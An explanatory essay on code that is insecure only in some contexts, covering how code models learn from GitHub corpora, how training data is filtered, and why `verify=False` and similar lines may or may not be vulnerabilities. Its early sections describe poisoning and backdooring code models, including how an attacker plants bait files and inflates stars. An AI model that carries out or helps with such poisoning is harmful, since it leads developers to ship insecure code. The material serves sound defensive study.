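# Context-dependent insecurity and the base rate of vulnerable code in public repositories

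## Code models, public repositories and poisoned training data

Context-dependent insecurity means that the same code is a vulnerability in one setting and harmless in another. For example, the Python line `requests.get(url, verify=False)` fetches a web page without checking the server's identity. In a test suite, the line might contact a temporary server on the developer's own laptop, which puts nobody at risk. In a banking client, it lets a stranger on the same wireless network pose as the bank and collect the customer's password. An attacker might also put the line in a public file, hoping that a company will train an AI coding model on it and that the model will then suggest the line to people writing banking clients. Because the line is identical in all three files, anyone trying to keep the attacker's file out of the training data has to identify it by something else.

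A weakness is a property of code that can lead to a security failure in some circumstances. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit in a particular deployed system. The line is a weakness wherever it appears, and it is a vulnerability in the banking client. The planted file does its harm through the model and may never run itself.

### How a code model learns

A code model is a language model, a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words, symbols or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. It writes code by adding one likely token after another. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), an early study of attacks on code models, attributes the models' accuracy to the many real decisions by working programmers recorded in the training files.

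During training, the model receives part of a file and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If a context occurs *n* times in the training files, and a certain continuation follows it *k* times, the average error is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of *k/n*. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 files contain `requests.get(url,` in similar contexts and 200 of them continue with `verify=False`, training pushes the model towards a probability of 20% for that continuation. The ratio is only a rough guide, because real contexts seldom repeat exactly and a model generalises across similar ones. Later stages of training can also change the probability.

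Still, frequent patterns do become likely suggestions. Schuster and colleagues looked at how Python programmers choose a protocol version for encrypted connections. The most common choice in their sample of GitHub repositories was a constant named `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, and Deep TabNine, a commercial autocompleter of the time, usually suggested it too. (Despite its name, the constant rules out the insecure versions 2 and 3 of SSL.)

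The error measure contains no term for security. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University, found that developers also seldom use security as a benchmark when they train code models. They aim instead to do well on tests of whether the code works, such as HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems.

### Where the files come from

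The code files a model trains on, known as its corpus, come mostly from public repositories, chiefly on the hosting site GitHub, and there are too many for people to read. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, an open corpus, covers 224 million repositories and lists 43.9 billion files, but 28.3 billion of those entries have no usable contents because the file was binary, too large or in no recognised language. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news summary of the release, explains that the company merged two existing lists of repositories and downloaded one snapshot of each repository. Copies of other people's projects needed at least five stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", to be included. Hugging Face warns that the corpus may include malicious code.

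*UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the filtering in more detail. The team began with a list of about 192 million public GitHub repositories and kept only the latest version of each project they retained. A first screening left 7.8 billion files. It rejected, for example, files in which letters make up less than a quarter of the text and files with long blocks of encoded data. Cleaning then blanked out passwords and keys and removed machine-generated and compressed code, which left 7.1 billion files. Finally, the team grouped near-identical files and kept about half of each group, favoring repositories with more stars, which left 3.98 billion.

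Containing `verify=False` does not affect whether a file passes these checks. Tu and colleagues describe the content checks in the first screening as evaluating "textual usability rather than compilation or semantic correctness". Test code also stays eligible, even for a smaller, more selective version of the corpus. For that version, a classifier sorted files into roles, including "test", but the selection rule excludes only the role for generated, empty or otherwise unusable files.

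Quality scoring may not catch what mechanical rules miss. The scoring prompt that Tu and colleagues used comes from *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report by ByteDance's Seed team on its own family of code models. The team asked a language model to rate 222,066 sample files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings, and dropped roughly the worst tenth of its GitHub files. The full prompt covers comments, naming, repeated code and hard-coded data, but not security. The nearest criterion is the absence of "syntax or logical errors", and `verify=False` is neither, because it turns the check off as the programmer intended. A tidy, well-commented client that skips the identity check should therefore score well. The filter also removes little, since 92% of the data in the Python part of Tu and colleagues' corpus already met the quality threshold.

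The repository filters in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) remove duplicates, code in the obsolete Python 2, repositories with exposed server keys, and benchmark solutions that would inflate the model's later test scores. In *daVinci-LLM* (2026), the first quality filter for crawled repositories was a minimum of ten stars, which measures popularity. CodeSearchNet, an older dataset of more than two million pairs of comments and code, was filtered for documentation, length and uniqueness, but *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) points out that the code was not checked for correctness or security.

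Some developers may still screen their training data. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes several proposed methods for filtering harmful content out of code corpora, but finds no widely adopted standard that would require dataset makers to look for known vulnerabilities or even document how common they are. The developers of the leading proprietary models may well do more than the open projects do, but outsiders cannot check because these developers have disclosed very little about their training data.

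### Poisoning, bait and trigger

Data poisoning is the planting or altering of training files to change what a model produces. The bait is the insecure code that the attacker wants the model to suggest, and the trigger is the surrounding code or text in which the attacker wants the bait to appear. Suppose an attacker wants payment software to skip the identity check. She publishes files that look like ordinary payment clients but contain the bait, `verify=False`. The trigger is whatever marks the file as a payment client, such as the name of the payment service near the top. If the attack works, the model suggests `verify=False` when a developer starts writing a payment client, and the attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computer.

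An attacker can also replace secure code with insecure code in otherwise ordinary files without adding a special marker, which is called triggerless poisoning. Some researchers use "poisoning" only for this kind of attack and call an attack with an added marker a "backdoor."

An attacker can get a file into a training corpus without breaking into any system because, as Schuster and colleagues observed, models train on thousands of repositories and every owner can change their own files. Popularity thresholds offer limited protection, since anyone can award stars from extra accounts or buy them from online services. At the time of the study, about 600 stars put a project among the 5,000 most popular in Python. The planted code does not have to work, because defenders have no effective way to test whether each training file does its job. The researchers kept their poisoned files free of syntax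 errors, which a filter would catch, but allowed other faults.

Security researchers treat this as a present danger. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who plants code in public repositories and inflates their popularity so that a model's developers collect it. In their example, a poisoned model completes a web application with a page-rendering call that bypasses the framework's built-in protections. The call is valid and would look normal in context to a casual reader. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) got a poisoned model to write code with improper input validation in up to 95% of cases when the developer's own formatting style matched the trigger. In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained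 to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine.

Neither Yan and colleagues nor Tran and colleagues measured what a handful of planted files would do among the four billion in a corpus like UltraData-Code, so their experiments are fairly indirect evidence about public repositories. Tran and colleagues studied model poisoning, in which an attacker trains an existing open model further and publishes the altered copy. This attack doesn't require planted files to get through data filters. Yan and colleagues did consider planted files, but mainly in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model to a task.

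### Searching for bad code, and scoring the search

The obvious tool for finding insecure code is a static analyser, a program that searches source code for known dangerous patterns without running it. Semgrep, CodeQL and Bandit are widely used examples. A typical analyser parses a file into a tree that represents its structure, so that spacing and line breaks make no difference, then compares the tree with a list of rules. One rule might match any call to the `requests` library in which the argument `verify` is `False`. More elaborate analysers also follow values through the program, so they can catch a call that passes the `False` in a variable. The analyser lists the places in the code that it flagged and names the weakness at each one. Researchers often use that list to define insecure code. Tran and colleagues, for example, counted a script as vulnerable if CodeQL flagged it for one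 of the weaknesses under study and as secure if it passed.

Such a rule flags the test suite, the banking client and the planted file, and all three do contain a weakness. How well it detects poison needs separate measures, which a hypothetical corpus of 100 files can illustrate. All 100 files call `requests.get`. An attacker planted five of them, each with `verify=False`. Of the 95 clean files, 19 contain the same setting for their developers' own reasons. The rule flags every file that contains the setting.

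| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Clean | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall, the share of poisoned files that the detector flags, is 100% (5 out of 5). The false-positive rate, the share of clean files that it flags, is 20% (19 out of 95). Precision, the share of flagged files that are poisoned, is about 21% (5 out of 24). If the attacker had disguised the setting in two of her files so that the rule missed them, recall would fall to 60% and precision to about 14% (3 out of 22), while the false-positive rate would stay at 20%.

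Classifiers with high recall often have modest precision, which is sometimes acceptable. The Seed-Coder team's classifier for finding code-related web pages had 99% recall and 45% precision, so more than half of the pages it selected were not code-related. The team accepted this because they filtered the selected pages again afterwards.

Precision also depends on how rare the poison is. Write *p* for the poisoned share of the corpus, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

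precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the same five planted files are in a corpus of 100,000, with recall still at 100% and the false-positive rate still at 20%, the rule flags all five and 19,999 clean files. Precision drops to about one in 4,000. A defender who deletes everything flagged removes the poison but also loses a fifth of the clean files.

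## When an insecure-looking line is a vulnerability

The rule in the last example flagged 19,999 clean files, all of which did contain the pattern it matches. Whether the code in one of those files could harm anyone depends on where it runs and what surrounds it. Programmers can record this context in several ways, but much of what they write never reaches a training corpus.

### Weakness and vulnerability

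The usual catalogue of weaknesses is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community list published by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that, "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". It defines a vulnerability as a flaw "resulting from a weakness that can be exploited", to the detriment of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that somebody can read data they shouldn't see, alter it, or stop a service from working.

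The definition of a weakness refers to circumstances, so calling a line a weakness does not establish whether its file meets them.

*Introduction to Vulnerability Theory* (Christey and Harris, 2009), a draft written to support the CWE, defines a weakness as a type of behaviour that could let an attacker break the security policy "if the behavior is made accessible to the attacker". Its example is a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits into the memory set aside for it. The call is a weakness wherever it appears, but it only does damage if an attacker can supply text that is too long. The draft defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a specific product or protocol that give someone access the policy forbids.

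That policy is rarely written down. According to MITRE, it is generally implicit in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. So someone reading a single source file has to guess what the programmer wanted to protect, and from whom.

Some weaknesses depend on context more than others. MITRE's glossary uses the word "insufficient" for properties that vary in strength, and gives randomness as the example, since picking a greeting message at random demands much less than generating an encryption key. It contrasts this with a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and which is "always incorrect". An overflow counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can trigger it, but it is a mistake in any setting. Context-dependent insecurity mostly concerns code like a weak random number generator, which can be a sensible choice for some purposes.

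Other bodies define a vulnerability differently, which causes some of the confusion. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists several definitions. Most require that someone could exploit the flaw, but one covers any software mistake that permits unintended behaviour.

### Four conditions, three hard cases

Together, these definitions imply that a weakness becomes a vulnerability when there is something worth protecting, an attacker can reach it through the weak code, that code runs in the deployed system, and no other safeguard stops the attack. If any of these four conditions fails, the weakness remains but nobody can exploit it unless circumstances change. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, notes that vulnerabilities can arise as late as a system's deployment.

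A test suite might contain `DB_PASSWORD = "test123"` for a database that it creates at startup, fills with invented customers and deletes a minute later. Static analysers flag hard-coded passwords, and this one is a weakness, since anyone who reads the file learns the password. But the password gives access to nothing of value, and the suite never runs in the deployed product, so two of the conditions for a vulnerability are not met.

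Whether a password in a test file is a vulnerability depends on circumstances that can change. A programmer might load a copy of the real customer table into the test database to reproduce a bug, or reuse the password on the production server because it was easy to remember. Either action could make the password a vulnerability without changing the line in the test file. Deleting the line later might not help, because Git, the version-control system behind most public repositories, keeps every past version of a file. Microsoft's *Manage GitHub Security Alerts* warns that a removed credential stays readable in the history.

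A second case is MD5, an old hash function that reduces any input to a 128-bit fingerprint. An attacker can construct two different inputs with the same fingerprint. This makes MD5 unsafe for digital signatures, because a signature on a harmless contract would also be valid for a harmful one with the same fingerprint. But a website might use MD5 only to cache finished pages, with the fingerprint of each page's address as the key. The programmer then only needs different addresses to get different keys. If nobody has chosen the addresses maliciously, the probability of a clash among *n* of them is about *n*²/2¹²⁹, which for a billion addresses is less than one in a hundred billion billion.

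Using MD5 to generate a cache key can still create a vulnerability. A file-sharing service might scan uploads for malware and store each verdict under the file's MD5 hash. An attacker could create a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, then upload the harmless one so that the service applies its stored verdict to the harmful one. The same hashing line could be harmless in another program, but here the cached value protects people and the attacker chooses the inputs.

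The third case is a web server that listens on the address `0.0.0.0`, which accepts connections from every network its machine is attached to. Listening on `127.0.0.1` instead limits it to programs on the same machine. Analysers flag `0.0.0.0` because it can expose a private service to strangers. But a container is a packaged program with its own isolated view of the network, so a server inside one that listens on `127.0.0.1` accepts connections only from within the container. It usually can't receive even the traffic that the operator means to forward to it, so listening on all interfaces is normal practice in containers. Who can actually connect depends on which ports the operator opens to the outside and on any firewall in front, and neither appears in the Python source. The operator may set the ports in a separate file or as an option when starting the container.

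### How programmers record the circumstances

The most formal record is a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable notice in which a supplier or another party says whether a known vulnerability in a component affects a particular product. VEX exists because a flaw in a component is often not exploitable in the finished product, according to NTIA, a US telecommunications agency. The issuer chooses one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out five justifications for "not affected".

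| Justification | What the author asserts | An example from CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product doesn't include the component | A product with no Java code can't have the flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library |
| Vulnerable code not present | The component is there without the faulty code | The compiler stripped out the function |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The faulty code never runs in this product | An application takes only random numbers from the encryption library OpenSSL and never calls the code behind its Heartbleed flaw |
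| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | An attacker can't influence the code so as to trigger the flaw | A logging routine runs only during installation or after a hardware fault |
| Inline mitigations already exist | A built-in protection blocks the attack | The device's own firewall, which the user can't change, shuts off the port |

These five map fairly well onto three of the four conditions: whether the code is there and runs, whether an attacker can reach it, and whether something else stops the attack. None covers the case where there is nothing worth protecting. That gap is sensible, because whoever writes a VEX statement usually can't know what a customer will store in the product, but it leaves the format with no natural way to describe the throwaway database.

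CISA is also strict about who controls the safeguard. In two of its examples, a product is safe from EternalBlue, an attack on Windows file sharing, because the relevant ports are disabled or a built-in firewall blocks them. The user cannot undo the protection in either example. The container's software supplier cannot claim this kind of protection, because any operator can open the port when starting the container. An operator who has left the port closed can claim it for that one deployment.

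The five justifications are assertions, and CISA leaves readers to decide whether to accept them. It warns that an attacker may divert a program into code that it never normally runs, and it doesn't cover chains of attacks that involve future or unknown flaws. Alrich (2023), a consultant who took part in the working group behind the document, objects that three of the justifications require the author to prove a negative. Checking that a component is missing is fairly easy, but showing that no attacker could ever control the code is harder. CISA has since archived the document, but the five justifications remain in use. Their meaning has drifted a little. Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* explains "inline mitigations already exist" as meaning that Docker has applied a patch, whereas CISA meant a protection around code that is still faulty.

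Since version 3.9, Python's standard hashing module, *hashlib*, has let programmers record in the code whether a hash is used for security. Its `usedforsecurity` argument is `True` by default, and setting it to `False` indicates that the program is not using the hash in a security context. Python added the argument because some versions of OpenSSL have a mode for US government standards (FIPS) that blocks MD5, which broke programs that used MD5 harmlessly. The proposal on Python's bug tracker gave the example of sorting objects into bins by their hash for fast lookup.

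Large projects often use MD5 for purposes other than security. Developers of OpenStack, a cloud platform, wrote that most of their software's uses of MD5 are not for security. According to a ticket for Django, a Python web framework, many places in its code use MD5 mainly to shorten values, but the login code uses it for passwords and should not carry the exemption.

The argument `usedforsecurity=False` doesn't make MD5 any stronger, and neither Python nor the tools that rely on the argument can check that it is true. Some of these tools are linters, programs that check code for style and common errors. Astral's documentation for the linter rule *hashlib insecure hash function* recommends either switching to a stronger hash or adding the argument. Its example of the second option is a function named `certificate_is_valid`, which compares the MD5 of a certificate with a known value. That sounds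 very much like a security use, but the rule accepts it. An attacker writing a poisoned file could add the argument as easily as an honest programmer could.

GitHub records context outside the file. According to GitHub's *Code scanning alerts*, its scanner labels alerts outside application code as test, library, generated or documentation code. The label depends only on the file's path, and users can't change a file's category by hand. The same function is therefore labelled as test code in a test folder and loses that label when someone moves the file out of it. Programmers can also dismiss an alert and give a reason. actions-cool's *Get a code scanning alert*, a guide to GitHub's API, lists three reasons: false positive, won't fix and used in tests. In August 2026, GitHub's *Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason* (2026) announced a fourth, for a vulnerability that remains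 in the code while an outside control such as a firewall reduces its risk.

Some of these records are much more useful than others to someone assembling a training corpus. `usedforsecurity=False` is part of the code, so it stays with it, and the file path survives if the corpus keeps it. But the reason for a dismissal is stored in GitHub's security pages, which only people with write access to the repository can see. A snapshot of the source files may therefore include a line that a maintainer examined and found harmless, but not the maintainer's explanation.

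### Can a function alone reveal a vulnerability?

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) tested this in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. They first surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading venues between 2020 and 2024, and found that 88% defined the task as judging one function in isolation. They then drew 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing all 300 functions and the patch that had fixed each one.

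Only 151 of the 300 functions were the source of a real vulnerability. The datasets had labelled every function that a security patch touched, including ones that the programmer had merely tidied up or adapted to the fix. The two researchers judged that a reader could not have identified any of the 151 vulnerabilities from the function's own code. They agreed on 98% of these judgements before discussing the rest.

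One of the functions, from Google's TensorFlow Lite, divides by `num_splits`, and the program crashes if that number is zero. Whether it can be zero depends on the functions that pass it in, which may not check it first. About nine in ten of the 151 cases similarly depended on either an argument the function received or the behaviour of another function it called.

The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They took 90 functions labelled "secure" and tried to invent a reasonable program around each one that would make it vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82.

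The high scores of published detectors are surprising if the functions hold so little information. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, ignoring the order and structure of the code. On BigVul, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 86%, against 96% for the best published technique. On Devign it scored 62% against 68%, but on DiverseVul only 11% against 48%. So on two of the three datasets, a program could do well by picking up on vocabulary that happens to correlate with the label.

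The finding that all 151 cases depended on context doesn't transfer directly to lines like `verify=False`. The datasets consist mainly of C code, and the researchers often found memory errors, which depend on the values that other functions supply. A disabled check or a hard-coded password is visible in the code, but the code doesn't show details of the deployment, such as what the database holds, who can open a connection, or whether a firewall protects it. Only two of the 151 cases depended on the environment in which the program ran. The study is therefore only weak evidence about how often deployment decides whether a line is a vulnerability, though it strongly supports the claim that looking at a function alone is seldom enough.

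Detectors have since started to examine more of the program. *DREA* (2026) pairs a strong model that forms hypotheses about possible vulnerabilities with a cheaper one that fetches the relevant code from the repository, and attributes most of its improvement to this targeted search. Lira, Fonseca and Baía (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, gave four commercial models 509 known vulnerabilities, with or without the functions that call the suspect function or that it calls. Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 score of at least 0.978 on the C cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 found the flaw and explained it correctly 93.6% of the time. Because the vulnerabilities were already known, these results mainly show how well a model recognises a flaw that is there. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) cautions that models can ignore added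 context, or do worse because of it when it is irrelevant. Even a model that reads the whole repository has no information about protections configured outside it, such as a firewall.

### What maintainers make of the alerts

The people who run a project know its circumstances, so their reactions to alerts are informative. gax-c (2023), in *[Review] Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses*, summarises a study in which developers rejected some proposed fixes because the misuse did the system no damage, and others because nobody had demonstrated an attack. They also wanted tools to skip test cases, archived code and code unrelated to security. A volunteer with a long list of alerts may understandably ask for a demonstration, but the lack of one is poor evidence that code is safe, because an attack that nobody has written up may still work.

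Maintainers also save themselves work by calling an alert irrelevant, so an outside check on their judgement is useful. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) observed in *To Fix or Not to Fix* that earlier studies of cryptographic misuse had not examined how valid or severe their findings were. They analysed 936 open-source Java applications to understand such findings in more depth.

A tool's errors may be fairly rare. In *Java Cryptography Uses in the Wild* (2020), researchers checked a static analyser's reports of cryptographic misuse by hand and found 74 of them (6%) to be wrong under the tool's own rules. Some of these errors occurred because the tool failed to follow code that fed data to a function in a loop. But a correct report can still be unimportant. After discussing the misuses with maintainers, the researchers concluded that not every misuse has severe consequences and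 that tools should consider the context of use.

### The case for calling it wrong everywhere

Many security engineers would reject this approach. They would argue that code is often copied out of the context that made it safe. For example, a programmer who needs a working database connection might copy the one in the test suite, including its password. These engineers would therefore treat an insecure pattern as an error wherever it appears. MITRE's *About CWE* makes the related point that removing weaknesses before deployment is much easier and cheaper than removing them afterwards.

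Developers copy code on a large scale. *CRYLOGGER* (2020), a paper on detecting cryptographic misuse in running apps, cites work by Fischer and colleagues, who found code taken directly from Stack Overflow in more than 15% of the apps on Google's Play Store. About 98% of those apps had at least one misuse. A code model can also spread a pattern by learning it from thousands of test files and suggesting it to someone writing a product.

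However, this evidence is about published examples and shows little about how often test code ends up in products. The rule would also forbid some tests that a careful project needs. For example, to check that a program rejects a document signed with MD5, a programmer has to create one. Some maintainers already turn down fixes for harmless misuses, so sending them more alerts about such misuses will probably not make them read the important ones more closely. Scanning code in the place it is copied to seems more promising. When a line from a test folder is copied into application code, it no longer has the path that marked it as test code, so the scanner can treat it as part of the product.

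The objection is still good advice about habits. When the safe version has no drawbacks, as with a stronger hash for a cache key, programmers may as well use it in tests too. The objection also applies more strongly to training data than to ordinary software, because a model's developer cares about what the model will suggest later. She can reasonably exclude a test file from the training data even if it is harmless in its own repository.

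### False alarms, accepted risks, undiscovered mistakes and malice

Maintainers can mean quite different things when they close an alert as "not a problem". The web server that listens on all interfaces illustrates this.

If the server runs in a container and the operator has opened no port to it, the weakness is real but nobody outside can exploit it, so as a vulnerability alert it is a false alarm. Some tools don't distinguish this kind of false alarm from a scanner error. DefectDojo, a program for managing security findings, files a flaw in code that never runs under "false positive", the same heading it uses when the scanner matched code that doesn't exist.

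Suppose instead that the operator has opened the port to the office network, knows that any employee could connect, and has decided that this is tolerable for an internal lunch menu. The vulnerability exists, but it is an accepted risk. GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* permits dismissing an alert when a fix would take more effort than it is worth. Under the guidance for DevGuard, another security tool, a finding that fits none of the "not affected" justifications isn't a false positive, and the user must either fix it or accept the risk.

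The operator may also have opened the port to the whole internet while debugging and forgotten to close it. If nobody has connected yet, the mistake has done no harm, so to the operator it feels just like a false alarm. It differs from an accepted risk because nobody decided to leave the port open. A maintainer who answers "we've run it this way for years" may be describing an accepted risk or a forgotten mistake.

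Malicious intent is separate from the four conditions, and neither of MITRE's definitions mentions it. An attacker can publish the same server, with the same address, so that models will learn to expose services by default. That file might never run and might protect nothing, so it may meet none of the conditions, and a perfect judge of vulnerabilities would then pass it as harmless. A beginner may also write a file full of serious vulnerabilities without meaning any harm. The text of a single line doesn't show the uploader's purpose.

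## Disabled certificate verification

The setting `verify=False` can be a false alarm, an accepted risk, a forgotten mistake or a plant. To judge which, a reader first needs to know what it turns off. It concerns TLS, the protocol that puts the "s" in `https`. TLS encrypts a connection and lets the client confirm which server is at the other end. `verify=False` keeps the encryption and drops the confirmation. (TLS replaced an older protocol called SSL, and many programmers still use the old name.)

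### What the client checks

When a client opens a TLS connection, the server sends a certificate, which contains the server's name and public key and is signed by the issuer. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) describes what the client should do next.

1. It checks the chain of trust. The client holds a list of root certificate authorities, organisations that it trusts to vouch for servers. A root may have signed the server's certificate itself or left the job to an intermediate authority, whose own certificate the server then sends too. The client follows the signatures upwards until it reaches a root on its list.
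2. It checks that none of these certificates has expired.
3. It checks the host name. If the program asked for `api.bank.example`, the certificate must contain that name.

A full check also includes steps such as finding out whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, but Georgiev and colleagues found that non-browser software mostly ignored these steps.

The chain check and the host name check stop different attacks. Anyone can create a self-signed certificate with the bank's name on it, and only the chain check will reject it. Anyone can also buy a domain and get a genuine certificate for it from a trusted authority. If an attacker presents that certificate in place of the bank's, it passes the chain check, and only the host name check will reject it.

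With both checks off, the attack is simple. A customer joins a café's wireless network, which the attacker controls. When the banking app looks up the bank's address, the attacker answers with her own. The app opens a TLS connection to her machine, accepts a certificate she made herself, agrees on encryption keys with her and sends the password. She then opens a normal connection to the real bank and relays messages between the app and the bank. The app works as usual, but she can read everything and change the account number in a payment.

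Georgiev and colleagues carried out this attack on real programs in their laboratory. They redirected each program to their own server, which offered a self-signed certificate with the right name, a self-signed one with the wrong name, and a genuine certificate issued for `AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us`. The programs that accepted at least one of these included the Android app of the large American bank Chase and payment libraries from Amazon and PayPal.

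The mistake is hard to notice because someone who only listens to the traffic still learns nothing. *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (Fahl, Harbach and colleagues, 2013) describes a developer whose app accepted any certificate and who said he had inspected its traffic with Wireshark, a program that records network data. He saw only encrypted packets and concluded that nothing was wrong. He had checked whether an eavesdropper could read the traffic, but not whether the app would accept an impostor's certificate.

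### The usual forms

| Where | Code | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Python, `requests` library | `requests.get(url, verify=False)` | One request |
| Python, standard library | `ssl._create_unverified_context()` | Every connection that uses the resulting object |
| Go, standard library | `tls.Config{InsecureSkipVerify: true}` | Every connection that uses the configuration |

All three turn off both the chain check and the host-name check, and all three are easy to search for. Other failures are harder to find. Amazon's payment library for PHP set `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST`, an option of the cURL networking library, to `true` instead of the correct value, 2. PHP converted `true` to 1, which made the cURL of the time check only that the certificate contained some name, even if it was the wrong one. PayPal's library had turned all checks off, and the April 2012 version meant to fix this made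 the same mistake as Amazon's, so a search for `false` would have missed both errors.

### Where the setting is acceptable

Local tests are the most familiar case where disabling certificate verification is harmless, because the traffic never leaves the programmer's machine. The test starts a server there with a self-signed certificate, since no public authority will issue a certificate for `localhost`. A normal client rejects that certificate unless the check is turned off. *Disabled TLS certificate check*, the documentation for a rule in the CodeQL analyser, accepts the setting in tests and advises against it everywhere else.

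Even a test seldom needs to disable verification, because the programmer can make the client trust the test server's certificate. Georgiev and colleagues recommended using a temporary list of trusted certificates for this, and in `requests` the programmer can set `verify` to the path of a certificate file. The Go developers made this change in their own examples. One version of an example file starts a local server and sets `InsecureSkipVerify: true`, with the comment "test server certificate is not trusted". A later version in the Go package documentation instead adds the server's certificate to the client's trusted list, which takes two extra lines. This version also runs the real check, so a test written this way would detect a break in that check.

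A program may also switch off the built-in check to run its own. The Go documentation says that `InsecureSkipVerify` is for testing or for use with `VerifyConnection` or `VerifyPeerCertificate`, two hooks where the programmer supplies a replacement check. A 2019 change to Go describes combining the setting with `VerifyPeerCertificate` as the recommended way to customise validation. According to the *crypto/tls* issue that prompted it, the maintainers had already rejected several proposals for new options by pointing to this combination. CodeQL's advice mentions only the use in tests, so it conflicts with Go's recommendation.

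The networking library libp2p connects computers directly to one another, without domain names or certificate authorities, so it can't use the ordinary certificate check. Each computer has a long-term key, and its address includes an identifier derived from that key. When two computers connect, each presents a self-signed certificate that contains its long-term public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The Go version of libp2p sets `InsecureSkipVerify` to turn off the ordinary check, then checks the signature and compares the key with the intended computer's identifier. An impostor would need the private key to pass. This is arguably stricter than the ordinary check, since no outside authority can issue a certificate by mistake.

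However, the replacement has to be correct. Go's example of `VerifyConnection` rebuilds the normal check in about ten lines, one of which passes in the expected host name. Without that line, the function still checks the chain but accepts a valid certificate for any domain. `VerifyPeerCertificate` is easier to get wrong. Go does not call it when a client resumes an earlier session. With the built-in check off, the list of verified chains it receives is always empty, so a function that only looks for problems in that list will never find any.

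Mail between servers is a less obvious case. The receiving server may have a self-signed certificate or one with the wrong name. Insisting on a valid certificate may prevent the message from arriving, while falling back to an unencrypted connection lets anyone along the route read it. RFC 7435 (2014), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, recommends encrypting anyway and calls the approach opportunistic security. Encryption without certificate verification protects the message from passive eavesdroppers. It doesn't stop an active attacker, but such an attacker could also have read the unencrypted message.

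This argument holds only if the alternative is plain text. A banking app has no reason to fall back to plain text, so its alternative to an unverified connection is an error message, which is much better. The same is true of a mail program that sends its user's password to a mail server.

Some scanners also need to connect to servers with bad certificates. A program that searches a company's network for expired certificates could not connect to the servers it is looking for if it kept the check on. Turning the check off is harmless as long as the scanner sends no secrets and treats whatever it receives as untrusted. But if the scanner logs in to each machine with an administrator's password, an impostor could collect the password.

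### Excuses that don't hold up

The most common bad reason for disabling verification is probably that the program runs on an internal network. In a mailing-list discussion of a proposal to make Python check certificates, Coghlan (2014), a Python developer, wrote that most organisations still relied on defending the edge of their network and therefore tolerated or even encouraged skipping checks inside it. He called this "actually a really terrible idea", though he blamed the technology industry for making secure systems so hard to use. An attacker who infects one laptop gets inside the network, where every unverified connection is open to attack.

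A company can avoid the problem by running its own certificate authority and adding it to the trusted list on its machines. That takes work, and the company might knowingly put it off. It then accepts the risk of unverified connections, which exists even on an internal network.

Programmers also justify disabling verification by saying that their client only connects to one server. Georgiev and colleagues quote a forum post with this reasoning and call it fallacious. Whoever controls the network can connect the client to a different server from the one the programmer chose.

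Others consider the data unimportant. One developer told Fahl and colleagues that the unverified connection in his app sent only the phone's model and serial number. It is debatable whether exposing this data matters, but an attacker can also alter the server's reply, so the developer would also need to know what the app does with that reply.

Disabling certificate verification may be a reasonable temporary workaround when, for example, a partner's certificate expires overnight and a programmer's client stops working. But the client will keep working after the partner renews the certificate, so nothing will remind the programmer to turn the check back on. Georgiev and colleagues found a module in ZenCart, a program for running online shops, that disabled the check for compatibility with "some Windows servers", according to a comment. The setting applied to every shop that used the module,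 regardless of which server it connected to.

### How test settings reach products

Georgiev and colleagues found that the Chase app replaced Android's certificate check with code that returned before its call to the real check, so the call never ran. They conjectured that a developer had disabled the check temporarily and that the change was left in the released app. They could not confirm this from the code, but based on their case studies, they warned developers against disabling the check for tests, because people forget to turn it back on.

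Fahl and colleagues closely examined 100 Android apps and 150 iPhone apps, found 82 with broken certificate checks, and wrote to the 78 developers responsible. Of these, 39 replied and 14 agreed to an interview. Five of the 14 had turned off the check because their test servers used self-signed certificates, then forgotten to restore it before release. Some of the others had deliberately used self-signed certificates in the product, for instance to save money, and others had trusted a library that turned out to skip the check by default.

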